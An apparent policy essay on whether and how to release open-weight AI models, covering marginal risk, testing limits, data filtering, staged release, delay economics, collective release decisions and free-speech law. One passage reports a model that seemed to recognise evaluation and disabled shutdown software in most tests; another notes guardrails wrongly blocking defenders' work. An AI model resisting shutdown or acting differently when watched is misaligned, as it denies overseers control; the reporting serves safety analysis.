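Developers then assess the model's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the risk from models anyone can already download. If several public models can do the same harm, withholding one more protects nobody. Thinking Machines relied on this argument for Inkling, which it did not consider one of the most capable models. It also asked whether Inkling might make harmful abilities easier to use, for instance by accepting images and sound as well as text. That question was sensible, since the applications that 10a Labs studied seemed to follow ease of access more than the number of available models.

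Marginal risk is measured against what is already public, so the baseline rises as better models are released. Suppose that every developer may publish a model up to 5 per cent more capable than the best public one, on some agreed scale. Ten successive releases at that limit would all pass, but together they would make the best public model 63 per cent more capable than at the start, an increase nobody had approved. A regulator can avoid this by also comparing each new model with the best one that was public on a fixed date.

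The baseline also includes other developers' mistakes. A developer that says its model is no worse than existing ones may be comparing it with models that nobody has properly tested. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies had released by October 2026, and found published safety results for only about 31 of them (3.6 per cent).

### Leaving a margin for later improvement

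A model can become more useful even when its weights don't change, as people write better software around it, learn how to instruct it and buy cheaper hardware. A developer that hosts a model can test it again every few months, but one that publishes the weights has to allow for these improvements before the release.

Testers can express the safety margin in time. Suppose, for illustration, that they find the longest task a model can complete in half of its attempts is two hours. They believe that the danger starts at 16 hours and that better tools double the figure every year. The model would then become dangerous after three years. To stay below the threshold for five years, it would have to start at no more than half an hour, because five doublings multiply the figure by 32.

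This probably overstates the problem in some ways. Gains from an unchanged model are likely to level off, and defenders may raise the line by repairing their systems. Newer public models may also overtake the old one, after which few attackers would bother with it. Bengio and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. A margin of a year or two might therefore be enough, provided other developers keep publishing. If regulators hold back later releases, the older file will remain the best one available for longer, and its margin will have to last longer too.

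Tse and colleagues therefore want warning thresholds set more conservatively for open-weight models than for hosted ones. How much more conservatively would depend on the settings in which people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could absorb the harm. Someone still has to turn these judgements into a number, and two careful people could easily choose different ones.

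### What a passed test does not show

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Zhang, who quotes him, adds that even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

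Testing can miss a dangerous ability partly because testers make a limited number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in a hundred attempts on average, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no success, and might report that the model cannot do the task. A user who downloads the model and tries 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Testers can make more attempts, but attackers will always be able to make more than they did. The calculation assumes that the user can recognise a success, which is easy for a program that either runs or crashes but may take months of laboratory work for a biological recipe.

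A model may also behave differently under test than in normal use. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, put DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through 34 evaluations in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can write their own instructions, so the higher figure is more useful for open weights.

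Tests also cover only the harms that somebody thought of. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, turned out after its release to be able to produce sexual images of children. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the host eventually removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, but that the model still circulates widely.

A failed test is much more informative than a pass. If a developer can adapt its own model to give dangerous help, outsiders can probably do the same once the weights are published, and reassuring evidence from elsewhere doesn't change that. An official can therefore stop a release with some confidence when a model fails, but should treat a pass as one of several reasons for allowing it.

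### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

A developer whose model fails can keep the weights private or try to make a less dangerous model. Adding protections at the end of training has worked poorly. Researchers have tried to remove particular knowledge from finished models by "unlearning", but Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this, apparently because the knowledge is still in the model.

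In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never been trained on hazardous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They trained one on unfiltered data, and for the others they filtered out documents about biology that could help somebody make a weapon.

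The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched every document for words on a list of suspicious terms, and passed any document containing fewer than two of them. More than 90 per cent of documents passed this stage, which kept the computing needed low. A small AI model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then checked the rest and selected which to remove. This second stage used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the language model. The researchers also tried a stricter version that removed every document the word list had flagged, about 8 or 9 per cent of the total.

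They measured the result with a multiple-choice test of harmless biological knowledge that tends to go with dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did badly on this test but matched the unfiltered model in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, covering 300 million tokens. Earlier protections had failed within a few hundred steps at most.

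O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, as a search tool would. A protection added after training helped, but none of the defences they tested held when an attacker both supplied documents and trained the model further. Leaving material out of the training data therefore protects best when the material is also hard to find, which is another reason for the controls on new pathogen data that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed.

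The retraining was also small, at 300 million tokens, or about 1/1,800 of what the models had already been trained on. A well-funded group could afford much more. The experiment shows that filtering makes the knowledge harder to restore, but not how much harder it would be for such a group.

The models were also weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the four-choice questions correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as these models. Thinking Machines suggests that a more capable model might deduce what the filter removed. Filtering may work better in biology, because much of the field's practical knowledge consists of specific experimental results that are hard to deduce. Even there, the evidence is mixed, since further training undid some of the filtering in the biological model Evo 2.

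Filtering dangerous material out of training data looks harder for computer security. Bengio and colleagues point out that the coding skill that makes a model valuable also helps it attack systems, so removing enough material to reduce the risk might also make the model much less useful. They also report signs that filtering works better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text.

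The UK AI Security Institute, whose staff worked on *Deep Ignorance*, ranks data curation and full-access audits at the top of its list. It describes its ratings as its researchers' best guesses and says that no current measure offers a hard guarantee. It ranks filters shipped with the weights lower because users can switch them off, though they still help against accidents and unskilled misuse. The institute also lists open questions, including how the contents of the training data lead to particular abilities, and whether developers could teach a model false information about dangerous subjects. Such false information would mislead a vaccine researcher who relied on it.

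### Releasing in stages

A developer can widen access to a model in stages, from private use through hosted access to published weights, and can stop at any point. OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at gradual release with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It announced the model in February 2019 but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

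Outside researchers studied the versions already available during the delay. Readers in a Cornell study rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for a version half the size. OpenAI said in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. But two researchers from Brown University had already published their own model in August, the same size as the full GPT-2, so the staged release kept models of that size off the internet for about six months. The episode shows that a developer can organise a delay and learn something from it, but because GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, there is still little evidence that a delay would contain a dangerous model.

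Each of OpenAI's stages was also irreversible, because it published the weights of a smaller version of the model. Thinking Machines proposes stages that widen access to the same model while the company keeps the weights. A few defenders get hosted access first so that they can repair their systems, and then the public gets monitored access. The company can also let customers fine-tune the model on its computers, so that it sees how people adapt the model while it can still cut them off. It publishes the weights only if the evidence supports doing so, and may never publish them.

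Hosted fine-tuning is probably the closest a developer can get to an open release without making one. But a serious attacker will avoid a service that monitors its customers and wait until the weights can be downloaded, so if nothing bad happens during hosting, the developer learns mostly about ordinary users. Giving outside researchers the weights would reveal more, but each additional holder is another possible source of a leak, as Mistral discovered with its early customer.

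A long staged release may also leave defenders less prepared, because they can practise only on models they can use. Thinking Machines therefore wants the stages to move quickly, but it admits that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify each step.

### What developers and governments required in 2026

In December 2025, the publication Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy for managing severe risks. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek places each new model at one of three levels in each area.

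| Level | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | As strong as the best open-weight model or stronger, but behind the leading hosted models | An analysis of how close it comes to unacceptable outcomes, or "red lines"; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without guardrails; approval by an ethics committee |
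| L3 | As strong as the leading hosted models or stronger | The same analysis, showing a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek must also consider a staged release at L2. If a model at L3 has no adequate margin, the company can delay its release, substitute another version or restrict some of its abilities, according to Inc. Russia. DeepSeek judges hosted access separately, so it could sell access to a model while withholding its weights. It has not yet withheld any model's weights under the policy, and it repeats that it intends to keep publishing weights.

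The policy is much better than none, and it covers most of the steps described above. Developers must record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, which is the right way to handle a moving baseline. But the levels depend on what other models are available. If a rival publishes a stronger open model, a DeepSeek model that would have been at L2 drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although its abilities are the same. Progress in hosted models can likewise move a model from L3 to L2.

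It is also unclear how severe the tests are. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists the test without guardrails as a condition at L2, but 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, says that every model DeepSeek plans to publish must take it. In 刘's account, the guardrails are the protections DeepSeek's own service puts around a model. Testing without them is necessary but weaker than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, because the model keeps its trained refusals. A regulator should ask DeepSeek whether it also retrains the model before testing it.

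The committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, legal, safety, product and other teams, and it can invite outside experts. Some of the people who approve a launch may therefore have bonuses that depend on it. DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that is still at an early stage. It commissioned an outside assessment of an existing model, V4-Pro-0813, from Concordia AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework by Tse and colleagues. Concordia AI published the results in November.

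Other Chinese companies had already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had launched the latest flagship in its Qwen series without publishing the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their new models, Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. Ding and Anderson link the reduced abilities to a government proposal, but Alibaba also has a commercial reason to withhold its best model, since customers then have to pay to use it. If Tencent and Moonshot filtered the training data, the reduction in hacking abilities may last, but if they used something like unlearning, other people may be able to undo it quickly.

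China's commerce ministry made the proposal in October. Besides the licences described earlier for the largest models, it would ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical national infrastructure or government networks, or of threatening military targets. This was a marked change of tone. In July, Xi Jinping had called for China to encourage open source (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*). That month a former White House adviser, by then at OpenAI, expressed surprise that Beijing still allowed the open release of a model as capable as Kimi K3, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

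A ban based on what a model can do needs a test, and the result will depend on whether officials test the model as the developer supplies it or after it has been adapted. A developer could pass the first kind of test by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Testing adapted models might bring many ordinary coding models under the ban, because skill at finding software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders.

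The American government's voluntary tests apparently don't cover open-weight models, as MacCarthy wrote in August. No such programme required Thinking Machines to bring in its four outside testers. Zhang finds that government rules on these risks, including California's law and the European Union's AI Act, have mostly required developers to document and disclose what they do, without prescribing particular tests. A modest addition would be to require developers to send officials their test results from the adapted version a few weeks before publishing a highly capable model. A developer that had done the test would lose little by sending the results, and one that had not would have to say so while the weights were still private.

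## Deciding whether to release or wait, and who decides

A model that passes its tests may still cause harm, and an official can either approve its release or ask for a delay. An editor has the same choice with a paper that could be dangerous to publish, as does an engineer with a radio dish powerful enough to message the stars.

### What a delay is worth

Economists worked out how to value such a delay in 1974. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a similar result about developing natural areas that year.

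Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a model is worth 10 if the model is benign and −60 if it is not, and that there is a 90 per cent chance it is benign. Publishing now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 on average. Never publishing is worth 0, so an official who considers only these two choices will approve publication.

The official could also wait until somebody finds out whether the model is benign, and allow publication only if it is. Suppose the delay reduces the value of a benign model by 1, to 9, because people get the benefits later. A harmful model would stay private.

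| Choice | If benign (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | −60 | 3 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 9 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 9 | −60 | 2.1 |

Waiting is worth far more than releasing now if it reveals whether the model is benign, and less if it reveals nothing. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) defines the option value as the average result of choosing after the facts are known, minus the average result of the best choice made beforehand. An official who could learn the truth without delay would get 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, so the option value here is 9 − 3 = 6. Delay reduces the average result by 0.9, since it matters only if the model is benign. Waiting is therefore better whenever it has more than a 15 per cent chance (0.9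 ÷ 6) of revealing the truth.

The answer also depends on how likely harm is. With the same payoffs, if the chance of harm is below about 1 in 61, the official should allow publication at once, even if a delay would settle the question for certain. If it is above 1 in 7, the official should not allow publication without learning more. Between those figures, an official who doesn't consider waiting will approve a release that should have been delayed.

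Nobody can measure the −60 for a real model, and two honest officials could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten. The calculation is still useful because it shows that an official who asks for a delay needs to know what someone will learn during it.

### Delays that teach nothing

Fisher writes that being able to postpone a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the same point about ignorance that nobody can resolve. A developer asked to wait eight weeks while two outside groups try to adapt the model has a reason to wait and an end date. If the request is to wait until everyone is confident, the official may end up knowing no more than before, which is the case worth 2.1.

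Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone acts. This is only partly true of AI models, because developers learn much of what they know about misuse by watching people use a model. If they have published the weights, they learn it too late for that model, though it may help with the next one. Hosted access gives them some of the same information while they can still change their minds.

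Delay can also do damage. The OECD's example is global warming, where postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Similarly, holding back a model that finds software flaws leaves those flaws unfixed for longer, and withholding data on a virus may slow vaccine development. An official should count these losses when deciding whether to wait.

Delay matters least for messages to other stars. If a message will take 50 years to arrive, sending it a year later loses almost nothing, so even a small chance of learning something useful would justify waiting. If the question of whether contact would help or harm really is undecidable, waiting will not answer it, but very little will be lost.

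### Ten holders and one release

The calculation assumes that one person decides. If several people hold the same information, the choice stays open only while all of them wait. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg show that someone is more likely to act as the number of holders grows, even if all of them want what is best for everyone.

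Suppose that ten companies have similar models, and that publishing any of them would do more harm than good. Each company considers the question honestly and independently, and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one publishes. In general, for N holders who each have a probability p of making this mistake, the chance of a release is

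P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With 50 holders, the chance that at least one releases is 92 per cent, even though none of them is greedy or careless. The outcome depends on the most optimistic holder, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

Bostrom and colleagues' clearest historical example is the release of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released them in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so because he thought a few could do little harm. They became the country's most reviled pest. Another example is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who noticed in 1939 that fission releases extra neutrons and at first told nobody. When war broke out he confided in colleagues, and Bostrom and his co-authors write that this triggered Britain's bomb project. That probably gives him too much credit, since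 George Thomson had decided in the spring of 1939 to warn the British government.

The 40 per cent figure assumes that the companies make their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release falls towards 5 per cent. If they copy only some of one another's safety methods, the chance is somewhere in between. But their standards do differ. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe that one company can publish a model with minimal evaluation when another considers it too dangerous to open.

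### Sharing, caution and voting

Bostrom and colleagues first suggest that the holders share their evidence and reasoning. This works well when their disagreement comes from knowing different things. But they may still disagree after seeing the same facts, and they may not know who the other holders are. If the dispute is about a hazardous finding, explaining it to more people is also a small release.

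Holders who can't talk to one another can each demand stronger evidence before acting. A holder who is inclined to publish should consider the case in which everyone else has decided against it, since only then does the holder's decision change the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far to raise the threshold for publishing under simple assumptions, including that holders' errors are typically as large as the differences in value between projects. With two holders, each should publish only if the estimated benefit exceeds about half the size of a typical error. With four, the estimated benefit should exceed the full size of a typical error.

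This caution has little downside in the model. Suppose four holders consider a harmful release, whose true value is below zero by the size of a typical error in their estimates. If each publishes whenever the release looks beneficial, somebody publishes about half the time. With the higher bar, somebody publishes 9 per cent of the time. If the release is equally far above zero, the higher bar lowers the chance that somebody publishes only from nearly 100 to 94 per cent. In the example of ten companies, each would have to cut its chance of error from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent to bring the chance that at least one errs down to 5 per cent.

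The holders can also agree on who decides. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest holder decide would remove the bias towards release, though the group would have to accept that person's mistakes. A majority vote is much more reliable. If each of the ten companies has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that six or more vote for a harmful release is about 3 in a million. Most of that improvement would disappear if the companies made the same mistakes.

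Researchers have deferred to a group decision before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss the risks together. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for resuming. If the holders can't vote, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each imagine a vote and follow the likely result. A company that knows nine rivals have had similar models for months without publishing them already has some evidence of how they would vote, although the rivals may be holding back for commercial reasons.

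It is less clear who should vote. If only the holders vote, everyone who thought the technology was a bad idea and never developed it has no say. If everyone affected votes, a release of model weights would need something like a world referendum. Bostrom and colleagues leave the question open, but note that the holders are fairly easy to identify. They also see a case for excluding any holder who intends to ignore an unfavourable result.

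Bostrom and colleagues argue that giving each holder a veto creates the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic holder then decides. If each of the ten holders has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a good release, the group blocks it 40 per cent of the time. With the payoffs from the earlier example, letting anyone publish loses 0.1 × 0.4 × 60 = 2.4 on average through harmful releases, while letting anyone block loses 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6 by preventing good ones. The veto is better only if the loss from a harmful release would exceed 90. It may therefore suit a finding that could start a pandemic, but it would be a poor general rule for AI models.

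### When the group is wrong

Bostrom and colleagues recognise that their advice would have prevented some admirable acts. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among those people would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral acts that turned out well more readily than those that turned out badly. They also suggest that the vote could include people without access to the information.

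*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that society already discourages people from acting alone. Dissenters can lose friends, funding, promotion or their freedom, and a general principle of conformity would add to that pressure. Its examples of dissenters include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. The essay accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but claims that people already understand the dangers.

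The history of fission gives reason to doubt that last claim. McMillan and Abelson published the first step towards plutonium in 1940 because they had not seen its connection with fission. A reader who commented on the essay gave a better reason to distrust the Ellsberg example, pointing out that many of the people who chose silence were involved in what the papers revealed. Bostrom and colleagues' model doesn't describe these people because they were not neutral judges of the common good. The model also fits badly when the holders are companies that profit from publishing or from keeping their AI models private. Before counting the holders' votes, an official should ask what each stands to gain.

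Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions usually keep the curse under control. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because later testing exists to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three.

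Releases of information differ from his drug example because a regulator can stop a drug at any stage before it goes on sale and withdraw it afterwards, but can do neither once a model has been uploaded. Armstrong thinks smaller companies need to worry less because governments can regulate their products away later. That is reasonable for an app, but governments cannot regulate away weights that people have already downloaded, whatever the size of the company that published them.

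### The case for publishing

The 10 in the example stands for benefits that a cautious official may undervalue, because the people who would have gained from a withheld model seldom know what they missed. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, sets out several of them. Outsiders can examine an open model for hidden faults before relying on it and adapt it to local needs. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 from Meta's Llama. The economic value is harder to establish. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent of national income worldwide in the long run, but they found little research on open-weight models themselves.

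Defenders sometimes need open weights too. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, and the company used open-weight models to help investigate. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the safety guardrails on leading closed models had blocked the work, mistaking it for an attack. This is good evidence that guardrails can obstruct defenders, but weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, because a developer could instead give verified defenders a less restricted hosted version.

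The commentary's broadest argument is that if only a few firms control the best models, everyone else must rent them on those firms' terms, which it calls "digital feudalism". This arrangement may be very hard to undo once the firms are entrenched, so withholding models can be irreversible too. In the earlier example, an 8.5 per cent chance that waiting leads to a lasting concentration of power as bad as a harmful release would cancel the whole advantage of waiting. Delaying a single model by two months is very unlikely to carry that much risk, but a permanent rule that strong models must be hosted could well. This is another reason to give every hold an end date.

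### The letter of July 2026

These arguments became a public dispute soon after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. American officials had considered measures against Chinese AI companies. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Treasury Secretary said the White House could sanction Chinese developers of open-weight models. On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, shared an open letter in what Fortune (2026) says was his first post on X.

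The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published by Microsoft, had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. They argue that open weights give small organisations access to AI, strengthen competition and let customers control their own data. They add that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers will use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The letter proposes no test for when a restriction is no longer premature.

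Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against companies that train models on rivals' outputs on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

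Amodei disagrees with the signatories mainly about who gains more from wide access. They expect defenders to benefit, by finding and repairing weaknesses together. He thinks attackers are at least as likely to gain more, and gives biology as an example, because a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence takes years to produce and distribute. Both sides may be right about different fields. A company can sometimes patch software within days of learning about a flaw, but nobody can vaccinate a country that fast. An official could therefore weigh a model's skill in biology more heavily than similar skill in finding software flaws.

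Signing and refusing to sign can both serve commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and many other signatories build products on models they did not train. Anthropic sells access to models that it keeps private, but so do Google and OpenAI, which both signed. An official can learn little from the number of signatories or Anthropic's refusal about whether a particular model is safe to publish.

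### Counting only the added risk

Many defenders of open weights say that an official should count only a model's marginal risk. The AI Frontiers commentary claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim is now harder to defend. Anthropic's doubts about Claude Opus 4.6, mentioned earlier, are one reason, and CBS News reports that the company also found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could discover this and ban the accounts because it hosts the model.

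The principle is still sound for a single release, but a developer who applies it to the harms should also apply it to the benefits. If similar models are already public, one more adds little to science or defence, though it may make customers less dependent on one supplier. A developer cannot consistently claim that a release would transform medicine and also that it gives nobody any new ability.

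Marginal reasoning also goes wrong when several developers use it at once. Suppose ten companies have similar unpublished models and each expects another to publish soon. Each can argue that its own release would add almost no risk. If all of them act on that argument, the models become public although no company has counted the harm. An official can avoid this mistake by asking what would happen if every company in the same position published for the same reason.

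### What the law allows

A government can only stop a release beforehand, and American law is most hostile to restrictions of this kind. Courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In 1931 the Supreme Court said that a government might prevent publication of the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. Forty years later it refused, by six votes to three, to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

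Model weights don't fit this wording well. The damage from releasing them may be irreparable, but it is seldom certain or immediate, because it depends on what other people later do with the file. The judge in the *Progressive* case and the Fifth Circuit in the gun-file case both considered it important that publication could not be undone, so a government would have some precedent to cite, although neither decision established a general rule.

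Whether weights are speech at all is also uncertain, as Vagle (2026) acknowledges in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. The closest American cases concern computer code. In 1999, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal appeals panel ruled two to one that export licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges could decide again. In 2000 another appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In 2001 a third agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did.

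The claim that weights express ideas is weaker than the same claim about source code, because programmers read source code and nobody reads trillions of weights. Developers can answer that researchers study weights to learn how models work. If courts followed the DVD case, a rule based on what a model can do would probably be easier to defend than one based on the opinions it produces.

Vagle argues that any licensing scheme should include protections for free speech, whichever way the courts decide. The Supreme Court described suitable protections in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time and, to keep a film off the screen, must go to court and prove its case. The court must then rule promptly. A licensing body for model weights could follow the same procedure. The deadline would also force officials to say early on what they expected a delay to reveal.

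A lighter rule would require tests without giving anyone the power to forbid publication. The AI Frontiers commentary opposes restrictions but accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and a documented decision by the developer. Amodei also wants mandatory tests, but he does not specify in his statement who could stop a release after a bad result. A rule that only required tests would be easier to defend in court, but it would leave the final decision with the company that wants to publish.

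European judges are more willing to allow orders that block publication in advance, but they too have had to consider what an order can achieve once the information is out. The British government obtained injunctions in 1986 against newspapers that had reported allegations from Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, and kept them in force after the book came out in the United States in July 1987. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1991 that the injunctions had been lawful until the American publication, but that keeping them in place afterwards violated the newspapers' freedom of expression because the contents were no longer secret.

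## Limiting harm after a release

An injunction achieves little once a secret is out, but officials can still limit what people do with a release they can no longer recall. To cause harm, someone has to find the information, get any equipment it requires, and reach a target that is still vulnerable. Other people can interfere at each step, though some measures work much sooner than others.

| Measure | Who has to act | How soon it can help |
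|---|---|---|
| Make the information harder to find and use | Hosts, and companies that run models for others | Hours |
| Warn the people exposed | The developer, a regulator or whoever discovers the leak | Hours to days |
| Repair the weakness | The maker of the exposed system, then everyone who owns one | Days to years |
| Control what else a user needs | Sellers of computing power, DNA or materials | At once if the controls exist, otherwise years |
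| Wait until the information loses its value | Nobody | Months to decades, or never |

Takedowns deter people with little patience, even though copies survive. Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers can also refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Many people use the largest models this way because the files are too big for their own machines. A determined user can rent computers and run the weights without those safeguards, so these obstacles mainly gain time for the slower measures.

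A warning can go out the same day, but the sender has to decide whom to tell. A private warning doesn't alert attackers but misses any exposed organisation the sender hasn't heard of, while a public one reaches those organisations but also the attackers. People who find a software flaw usually compromise by telling the software's maker first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is to tell the public after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner.

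### The Windows flaw behind WannaCry

In 2017 a private warning made a stolen secret much less dangerous a month before it leaked. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had found a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network, did not disclose it, and built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. According to *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2017), the agency alerted Microsoft when it realised that the Shadow Brokers had stolen the tool. Russo infers the same because Microsoft fixed the flaw when the Shadow Brokers had published only screenshots listing codenamed files.

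Microsoft released a fix on 14 March for the flaw that EternalBlue exploits, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April. Anyone could then download it, but it didn't work on computers with Microsoft's update, which many lacked. From 21 April, according to *WannaCry ransomware attack*, researchers reported tens of thousands of machines infected with a backdoor that the Shadow Brokers had leaked on the same day as EternalBlue.

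On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, somebody released WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files, demanded 300 dollars in bitcoin, and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run the hospitals, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

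A researcher found the quickest remedy that evening. Before locking a machine, each copy of WannaCry tried to contact a certain web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. The researcher made the address answer, and WannaCry stopped locking new machines. Microsoft had to warn cautious administrators that blocking the address would let the attack resume. The remedy depended on a mistake by the attackers, which nobody can plan for.

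Every infected NHS organisation was running either unpatched Windows or a version that Microsoft no longer supported. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the fix had been available since March. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent critical alerts in March and April. But the health department had no way of checking whether anyone had acted on them, and NHS Digital could not order a hospital to fix its systems. It had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

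Poor communication also did damage. Of the 80 affected trusts, 46 had no infected machines, and some of these had shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice came too late. Many organisations had lost their email, so staff used WhatsApp on their own phones. A warning plan therefore needs a channel that still works during an attack.

Schneier thinks the March fix prevented "a true disaster". He is probably right, because most Windows computers install updates automatically and a tool that worked on all of them would have spread much further. Nobody can measure how much the fix helped, though, because the larger outbreak didn't happen and the web address also limited infections.

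If enough people install a fix, it can also protect those who don't. Suppose that an infected computer would infect ten others before its owner cleaned it, if none had the update. If 80 per cent have the update, it infects two, and the program still spreads. Above 90 per cent, it infects fewer than one on average, and the outbreak dies out. But an attacker who has chosen one hospital doesn't need the program to spread, so only that hospital's own updates will protect it.

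Releasing a fix also gives information to attackers, who can study what changed. Russo points out that Microsoft's update effectively disclosed the flaw this way. Once a fix is out, people who haven't installed it are in more danger than before.

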